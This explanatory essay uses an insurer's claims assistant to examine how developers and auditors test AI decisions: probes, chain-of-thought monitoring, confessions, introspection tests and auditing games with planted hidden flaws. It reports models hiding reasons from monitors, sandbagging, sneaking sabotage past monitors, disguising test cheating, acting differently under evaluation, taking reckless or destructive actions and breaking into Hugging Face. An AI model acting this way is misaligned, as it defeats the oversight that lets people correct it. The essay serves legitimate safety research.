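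Another problem is that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. If the customer's file mentions two earlier claims, an oracle could recover that fact and guess that the model was suspicious. The insurer could have made the same guess by reading the file.

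Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with facts that weren't in the text. They trained models on the tastes and backgrounds of 100 invented people, gave each model a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. So the oracles can recover some information that a reader of the prompt couldn't, but not reliably.

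The J-lens also turns activations into words, but without a second model that could introduce false information. It ranks the tokens that an activation would tend to make the model output. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. When the model began to answer ordinary questions, such as what 17 times 23 is, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

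That result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which two words to count. An investigator who didn't know the secret would have seen those words listed with "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and might not have noticed anything odd.

Gurnee and colleagues discuss other limits of the J-lens. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate. If the list contained "fraud", "customer" and "insurer", the investigator couldn't tell whether the model represented the customer as defrauding the insurer or the reverse. Some lists make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

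The J-space also accounts for no more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations at any layer. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve it. A harmful behavior as automatic as grammar could therefore be missing from the list. Outsiders can try the method themselves, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model.

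### How much a low score proves

Suppose the fraud probe gives the customer's conversation a score of only 0.1. This is evidence that the model didn't suspect her, but its strength depends on how often the probe misses suspicion in conversations like hers.

The basic linear probe for Gemini shows how much the value of a low score can vary. On short prompts, it missed 13.7 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of ordinary requests. If 5 percent of short prompts were attacks, attacks would make up about 0.7 percent of the unflagged ones. On long prompts, the same probe missed 99.1 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless prompts. If 5 percent of long prompts were attacks, attacks would make up 4.98 percent of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore strong evidence that a short prompt is harmless, but almost worthless as evidence about a long one.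 The developer can't see this difference from the score alone and can find it only by testing the probe on prompts of each length.

Even a well-tested probe detects only the property that its training labels defined. The fraud probe could be perfectly accurate and still give a low score if the model had confused the customer's earlier claims with this one, or had refused the claim because she wrote like someone who would never appeal. The developer could train a probe for each of these faults if it had thought of them and could collect labelled examples. Low scores from ten such probes would be evidence against those ten faults, but hardly any evidence about faults that no probe was trained to detect.

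## What can be learned by questioning the model?

The insurer can't read the activations of a model it rents, but it can ask the assistant why it refused the customer's claim. It can repeat the question, change the details and point out contradictions. The usefulness of the replies depends on whether they are connected to what caused the refusal.

### Trusting a model the way people trust each other

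In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, propose judging AI systems through dialogue, which they call interactive explainability. They think mechanistic interpretability may prove impractical on its own, because a network spreads each function across so many parts. People face the same difficulty with one another. Nobody can inspect the roughly 100 billion neurons in a colleague's brain, but colleagues can still predict and trust each other by asking for reasons and testing the replies.

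Chater and Myers list five checks. A questioner can ask what the system would say if an assumption changed, ask it to justify what it said or did, compare its answers to related questions, see whether it stays coherent through a long conversation, and confront it with contradictions. They want users to keep doing this after a system's release, instead of leaving it to the developer's safety tests.

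*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's justifications aren't explanations, because they don't reflect the computation behind its output. Chater and Myers accept that inferring causes from a model's words is much riskier than inferring them from a person's, but they think the difference is smaller than it looks. Psychologists have found that people often confabulate, making up plausible reasons for their choices without knowing it. Society works anyway, because people test each other's reasons instead of just accepting them.

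This argument lowers confidence in people's explanations more than it raises confidence in a model's. If a claims handler gives a made-up reason for a refusal, her manager can often guess the real one, because the manager has also been tired, hurried and suspicious. Chater and Myers acknowledge that trust between people rests partly on shared biology and experience. They also warn that a system could pass every check and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive the questioner. They argue for the method but don't report a test of it.

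Conversation seems to help people follow an explanation. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju compared a dashboard with a conversational interface and found that conversation could give users a better understanding of an AI system. However, they added conversation to existing explanation techniques, so the result provides little evidence about a model's own account of itself.

Questioning a model also has an advantage over questioning a human witness, who remembers the first question when she hears the second. The insurer can start a new conversation with the model, submit the same claim with one detail changed, and repeat this a thousand times.

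### Planting a hint and looking for an admission

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it often reads like a record of how they decided. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study that tested whether it is one. Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models mentioned them. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open model, 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that included it, so a long and careful explanation is not necessarily a complete one.

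Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a particular wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Some of those switches may have happened by chance, so a few of the chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint may have omitted nothing that affected the answer.

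Five of the six kinds of hint added text to the question. The sixth moved the suggested answer to the first position and rarely changed a model's choice. Young used two methods to judge whether a model had acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any chain of thought that contained certain key phrases as an acknowledgment, and sent the rest to three other models for a vote.

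| Hint pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
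| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ most on the professor hint. A model can mention the professor's opinion, claim to work out the problem independently and arrive at the professor's answer. A search for key phrases would count that as an acknowledgment, but a judge deciding whether the answer depended on the professor might not. Results also vary for a single model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of the hints that influenced it in Young's version, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts. These percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often any model acknowledges its influences in general, but they are good evidence that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer, because both experiments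 found many such cases.

Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint when it was a claim about their own earlier answer. This is a problem for Chater and Myers, whose cross-examiner reminds the system of what it said yesterday. The reminder may push the model towards its old answer, which the model may then justify without mentioning the reminder. To check consistency, an insurer should ask the second question in a new conversation and leave out the first answer.

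Every hint in Young's experiment also pointed to a wrong answer. Young mentions a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Models may therefore be least likely to mention the influences that seem most reasonable, which could easily include a note about a customer's earlier claims.

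A customer who sees only the final answer also misses most of the model's admissions about the hint. By a rough count of key phrases, the models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the admission, but a simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the working, including the hint.

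Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting anything, by asking two questions that can't both be answered yes, such as whether the customer's leak was sudden and whether it was gradual. If the model answers yes to both and gives a good argument each time, at least one argument can't be the real reason for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without hints or extra instructions, and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely so. Asking contradictory questions is close to the consistency check that Chater and Myers recommend, and it works on a rented model.

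### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still help catch misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor, either a person or another model, can use the chain of thought to tell that a model is doing something dangerous. When a harmful action requires reasoning, monitoring works only if that reasoning appears in the text in a form the monitor can read.

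There is a good argument that a model's written working will often reveal the steps behind its answer. An ordinary language model can't fit a long calculation into the single pass through its layers that produces each token, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant has to work out a payment for three damaged rooms, each with a different depreciation rate, subject to a deductible and an overall limit. If it also took 10 percent off for customers who seemed unlikely to appeal, that step would probably appear in the working, because the later sums depend on it.

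A refusal needs much less work. The model can react to a note on file within a single pass, then write a paragraph about clause 14 that plays no part in the decision. Young describes earlier experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially between tasks, as one would expect if models need the text for only some of them. The insurer would therefore learn more from the chain of thought behind a complicated payment than from that behind a simple refusal, although the customer has more reason to want the refusal explained.

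In December 2025, in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company said that monitoring reasoning text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. The accompanying paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced three kinds of test for measuring this:

- An intervention test changes something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
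- A process test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as one that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome test uses a property of the result that researchers can verify, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

The score combines the monitor's recall with its false positive rate. Its name, g-mean², refers to the square of a geometric mean, which is simply

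recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor that catches 80 percent of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10 percent of good behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, even though it catches all misbehaviour. Monitors generally scored higher when the chain of thought was longer, and when they had access to it rather than to actions alone. OpenAI has since released datasets and code so that other developers can run the tests on their models, although some tests use private data.

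### How training against a monitor can spoil it

If a developer finds incriminating sentences in a chain of thought, penalising them in training can backfire. Suppose the insurer's developer gives the assistant one point for every claim it closes, and takes away a point whenever a monitor reads in the chain of thought that the assistant refused somebody because she seemed unlikely to appeal.

An assistant that judges every claim fairly closes 60 percent of them and scores 0.60 on average. One that refuses timid customers and writes down why closes 90 percent, but the monitor catches it in half of all cases, so it scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. A third refuses the same customers but writes only about policy clauses, so the monitor finds nothing and it scores 0.90. Training favours the highest-scoring behaviour, so it moves the model towards treating customers unfairly without writing down the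 real reason.

Without the penalty, the open and silent versions would both score 0.90, so training would not favor silence. The assistant would still be unfair, but the developer could read about the unfairness and change the reward. With the penalty, the monitor's reports fall to zero, and the developer may conclude that it has solved the problem.

Developers therefore try not to score reasoning text at all, but this is difficult. OpenAI found that it had accidentally scored some during training and published an investigation. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. An outside review is more reassuring than a developer's word, but this one covers only one accident at one company.

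Even if a developer never scores the text, it could become less useful for monitoring for other reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model might write differently if it learns, from training or from its prompt, that somebody is monitoring it. Some experimental models also reason in numbers that they never convert into words, which leaves a monitor with much less to read.

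### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. Among longer chains of thought, the difference between the models mostly disappeared, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed the answers Astra tended to give, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. The insurer would have the same problem if a note on file changed the assistant's decisions while its reasoning discussed only the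 policy. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround that cheated the test as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about getting around the rule.

Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. This reflected a real improvement in some health questions, where Astra's final answers mentioned the added opinion more often. In another test, however, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them in more conspicuous places. Monitors that saw both the actions and the reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

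Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that suggest the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because the model no longer has to write out its reasoning for tasks it can now do in a single pass.

To measure how well models can control their chain of thought, OpenAI gave them questions with instructions about how to write it, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. An earlier OpenAI study found that models struggled to control their reasoning text and concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but that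 conclusion no longer fits the company's best model.

Two of the published examples show why the kind of task matters. When asked to solve a multi-step physics problem while alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied, but its whole calculation remained readable. When asked which American official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. Unlike the physics problem, this question only required recalling a name. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. However, when researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

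OpenAI stresses that most of these worrying results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The second point is less reassuring because Astra sometimes suspects that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested a near-final version, and at one of the highest reasoning settings the model wrote in 41.1 percent of samples that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The 41.1 percent figure comes from reading the chain of thought, so it might miss cases where the model recognised the test but did not write that down.

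It is still unclear why Astra's control over its reasoning text increased during training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on that text, so avoiding the penalty in the insurer's example may be necessary but not sufficient. Astra also uses a looped design, which passes activations through some of the same layers more than once and so allows more computation between written words. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause the increase in control. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are safe. This promise is hard to assess until the company specifies the limit.

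### Rewarding a model for confessing

If a chain of thought becomes less informative, a developer could train the model to report on itself. OpenAI presented a method for this in December 2025 and calls the reports confessions. After the model answers, it writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the answer's score.

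In the insurer's example, the unfair assistant would score 0.90 for closing claims whether or not it confessed, and would earn a separate reward for an honest confession. Unlike the monitor's penalty, this reward would give it no incentive to hide its unfairness. The reward would also give it no incentive to become fair, so the developer would still have to act on the confession.

It is hard to tell which confessions are honest. A developer can score a confession about cheating on a coding test by inspecting the code, but it can't easily score one about refusing timid customers unless it has already discovered that pattern. The method therefore depends on a model that is honest about known faults also being honest about faults the developer hasn't found. The model would also need some access to what caused its behaviour, since it can't knowingly confess to a tendency it can't detect. In Astra's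 system card, OpenAI mentions confessions and activation monitoring as possible ways to maintain oversight.

### Does a model notice what happens inside it?

Anthropic tested that access directly in experiments it first published in October 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes inserting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The researcher knows the correct answer in advance, which is not the case for most questions about a model's inner state.

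To find the activations for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. If the activations are *h*, the difference is *v* and the chosen strength is *s*, the inserted version is

*h* + *s* × *v*

For example, if the activations were only two numbers, with (3, 1) for bread and (1, 2) for the average word, *v* would be (2, −1). At a strength of 2, the software would add (4, −2) to the activations while the model reads the question and writes its answer.

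Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model had to report the thought before writing the concept's name, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 control trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, though their actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

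In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean" and the model denied having an injected thought, then remarked that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, the model became absorbed in the concept or wrote nonsense. Even successful replies contained details that nobody could verify, such as a feeling that the thought was "overly intense", and Lindsey suspects that the model made some of them up. When the model was not told about the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed anything about the inserted concept.

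In another of these experiments, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier activations, as a real report of intention should. The result also shows that someone with access to the activations can give the model a false memory of an intention.

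*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how open models detect inserted concepts, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The researchers found a group of features that promote the answer "no" by default. An inserted concept activates other features that suppress this group, so the model can answer "yes". When the researchers returned the default features to their normal levels, the detection rate fell from 39.5 percent to 10.1 percent, although the concept was still present.

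Gemma's default of denying that it has thoughts comes from its training as an assistant. Before that training, it claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not the researchers had inserted one. The finished model had no false alarms, but it detected only 10.8 percent of concepts inserted at a moderate strength. The researchers suspected that assistants learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests, so they removed the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. Detection rose to 63.8 percent and false alarms to 7.3 percent. The model both noticed a thought and named it correctly in 24.1 percent of trials, up from 4.6 percent.

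How reliable a reply is depends on these rates and on how often a concept is inserted. If half of all trials contain an inserted concept, 47 percent of the finished model's "no" answers are wrong, so a "no" is little better than guessing. With the altered model, 28 percent of the "no" answers are wrong and 90 percent of the "yes" answers are right. But if only one trial in a hundred contained a concept, 8 percent of the altered model's "yes" answers would be right.

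Some researchers doubt that this is introspection. Macar and colleagues discuss work by Godet, who found that inserting a concept into another model also pushed that model towards answering "yes" to unrelated questions, including whether 1 + 1 = 3. Lindsey had checked for this effect in Claude and didn't find it, and Godet later found above-chance detection in a task that didn't involve yes-or-no answers. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can notice a disturbance and then make up what it was about. Some models probably can detect certain disturbances inside them but are much less reliable about what those disturbances mean.

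For the insurer, the main limitation is that an inserted concept is an anomaly, because nothing in the prompt would lead the model to process the concept of bread. If the assistant became suspicious after reading a note about earlier claims, its suspicion would be an ordinary response to its input, so a mechanism that detects anomalies might not react.

### Cross-examining the insurer's assistant

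Suppose an investigator at the insurer now questions the assistant about the customer with the leaking pipe. She first asks why it refused, and it replies that clause 14 excludes gradual leaks. This gives her a reason she can compare with the policy and the customer can dispute, but it doesn't establish that the clause caused the refusal.

She asks the assistant what it would have decided if the plumber had reported a sudden burst, and it replies that it would have approved the claim. She can test this prediction by submitting the claim again in a new conversation, with the plumber's report changed to describe a sudden burst. If the assistant approves it, she knows that the report matters to the decision, even if the prediction was a lucky guess, because the evidence comes from the second submission.

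Then she asks whether the note about the customer's two earlier claims affected the decision. The assistant says that it did not. This reply is very weak evidence, because the hint experiments show that models often leave out such influences, and a model may deny things about itself by default. As with retrieved documents, she learns more by removing the note. Even without the model's probabilities, she can submit the claim 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, and compare the number of refusals.

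With her fourth question, she tests the assistant by falsely saying that it approved an identical claim yesterday and asking it to explain the difference. It apologises and offers to approve this one as well. The assistant has accepted a false statement and abandoned its decision without a reason, though someone following Chater and Myers might take this for a system that corrects itself when challenged. To find out whether its corrections respond to real errors, she has to challenge answers she knows are right as well as ones she knows are wrong, and see whether it defends the right ones.

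Finally, she asks whether it treats customers differently if they seem unlikely to appeal. It says it treats everybody equally. Training could have produced that reply in a fair assistant or an unfair one, so the answer isn't evidence either way. She can instead write 200 claims in pairs, with each pair giving the same facts in a confident style and a hesitant one, and compare how often each style is refused. A large difference would show that style affects the decision. Finding no difference would be good evidence of fairness only if the assistant treats her invented customers as it treats real ones, which it may not do if it recognises the test.

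## Can investigators find a hidden flaw with only partial access?

The insurer's investigator wrote her 200 paired claims because she already suspected that the assistant treats hesitant customers badly. An auditor without a suspicion has a harder job because she also has to work out what to look for. What she can find depends partly on how much of the system the developer lets her see.

### What each kind of access adds

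With black-box access, an investigator can only submit claims and read the replies. If the developer also shows her the chain of thought, she may find a remark that a customer seems unlikely to appeal, although models often omit such reasoning. White-box access to the activations and weights lets her train a probe, change an activation to see whether a refusal turns into an approval, or retrain a copy of the model to see whether a suppressed behavior returns.

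Training data and documentation can point to the cause of a flaw. Suppose the developer's records show that the assistant earned a point in training for every claim it closed. An auditor who reads this has good reason to suspect unfair refusals before she runs any test, without having to understand the model's activations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used internal documents when it reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft internal review of it, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

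### Planting a flaw and sending someone to find it

To measure how well auditors find flaws, researchers train a known flaw into a model and ask people who haven't been told what it is to look for it. This is called an auditing game. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting faults in the scoring. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found it.

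People can therefore find an objective that a model conceals, at least sometimes. But four teams and one model are too few to show which tools work, and nobody can repeat the investigation after learning the answer. To avoid the problem of repetition, Bricken and colleagues replaced the people with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues also used agents and built 56 flawed models for them to investigate.

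All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and each has one of 14 flaws. Some flaws, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary replies, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

The researchers planted each flaw in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the flaw, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the flaw. Many of the models then revealed the flaw when asked, so the researchers collected these replies, had another model remove the revealing parts, and trained the flawed models to give the edited versions. They also trained half of the models with the original replies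 as examples of what not to write, and these models concealed their flaws better.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that can chat with the flawed model and, in most runs, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses. The run succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each flawed model and each tool.

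### Which tools helped

The most useful tools drew out text that the flawed model wouldn't normally write as a chatbot. With text completion, the model continues a passage that the investigator supplies without any chat format. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. None of these tools did better than ordinary chat until the researchers added a helper model to write varied prompts.

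| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

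White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training to hide it. With these models, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9 percent success rate, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. With models that had the stronger training to hide their flaw, the tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, were among the better white-box tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 flaws.

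Sometimes a tool provided the missing clue. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, and with that hint the investigator succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling and the helper model.

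User sampling, in which a model writes the user's side of a conversation, exposed the model that was too kind to Anthropic researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then asked it for feedback while claiming to work at different AI companies, and noticed that it favoured Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped with this flaw.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

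A tool that can produce the right evidence may still not improve the investigation. The investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming problems and the format of their inputs and outputs, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw.

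Other tools misled the investigator. Models with activations shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. Petri's transcripts revealed more about models that gave in to mistaken users, and the investigator found that flaw in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But after reading the transcripts, it asked the model only about a third as many questions of its own, and the number of runs in which it found an easier flaw, a strong concern for animal welfare, fell from 60 to 37.

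These results partly reflect the abilities of the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. A more capable investigator, human or artificial, might make better use of a list of active features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the need for helper models may shrink as agents improve. The comparison gives a buyer good reason to ask who will use an expensive white-box tool and how they will follow up on its hints, but not to dismiss the tool.

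### Why a planted flaw may be easier to find

Text completion with the helper found the flaw in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, and in 82.6 percent of runs on those with the stronger. Its overall success rate was 58 percent, which implies an average of only about 31 percent for the models that learned from conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw tends to reproduce them when asked to continue a document. If the insurer's assistant learned to refuse timid customers because training rewarded closed claims, it would have no such documents to reproduce.

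Sheshadri and colleagues give another reason for caution. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal representations, often in a way that researchers can read. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave a more diffuse trace. But the model may not have been trained to hide an accidental flaw, which would make it easier to find than one the model was trained to conceal.

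The investigator also knows that there is a flaw and has ten guesses. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is a flaw, and if she used the same procedure on a sound model, she would report ten flaws that don't exist.

It is also hard to say how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a certain kind of flaw, and her method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 87 percent of such flaws, about the best rate in AuditBench, a clean result reduces the chance to 1.4 percent. If it finds 22 percent, the average across tools for the hardest group of models, the chance falls only to 8 percent. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for flaws that arise by themselves.

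### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. An auditor with the weights can calculate, instead of guessing, which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. She can also retrain a copy to check whether the model has an ability it appeared to lack. That check matters most if a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. In a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

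*AuditBench* is probably the best evidence that partial access can be enough, because its three most successful tools don't need the weights. But they need more access than most customers get. The developer has to let the investigator write the start of the model's reply, or send text without the chat format. The insurer may have only ordinary chat, with which investigators found the flaw in about a third of runs.

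*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the system itself, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. It does not settle when an auditor needs more. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, as some current models appear to do.

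The main objection to stronger access is security. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's guardrails, and every outside auditor who holds a copy is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can know what. An auditor can also work on the developer's computers, so that the weights stay there. This solves much of the security problem but doesn't protect trade secrets, because the auditor still learns how the company builds its models and may later work for a competitor.

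### What developers find inside their own models

Developers have full access to their own models, so their system cards, the published reports on a model's tests and risks, give some idea of what white-box evidence adds. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test. Ordinary tests had apparently made the model look slightly better than it was.

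In June, Anthropic reported in the system card for its Mythos 5 model that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Internal evidence indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressions as it took them. It also sometimes recognised, without writing it down, that it was in a test. The evidence about transgressions is useful because a model that misunderstands a rule needs a different fix from one that knowingly breaks it. But the card's summary compares Mythos 5 with earlier models by their behaviour in tests, so the internal evidence mostly helps to interpret the result.

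Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 also relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low risk. It states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new worrying properties. This is a reasonable argument, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

Readers of a system card can't examine the model's activations, so they also have to trust the developer's account of them. Independent testing before release provides a partial check, and METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026.

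### Evaluators inside the company

By then, two developers had promised outsiders much more access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access".

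Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to more than the finished model. They had usually tested only that model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that this could not have caught failures like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it. Much of the risk depends on whether the company's monitors cover that use and how its staff respond to warnings, and evaluators can't learn either by querying the finished model.

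Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

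Only METR has this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews a single chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs approval to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators must have expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. It compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is weak on independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose who examines them.

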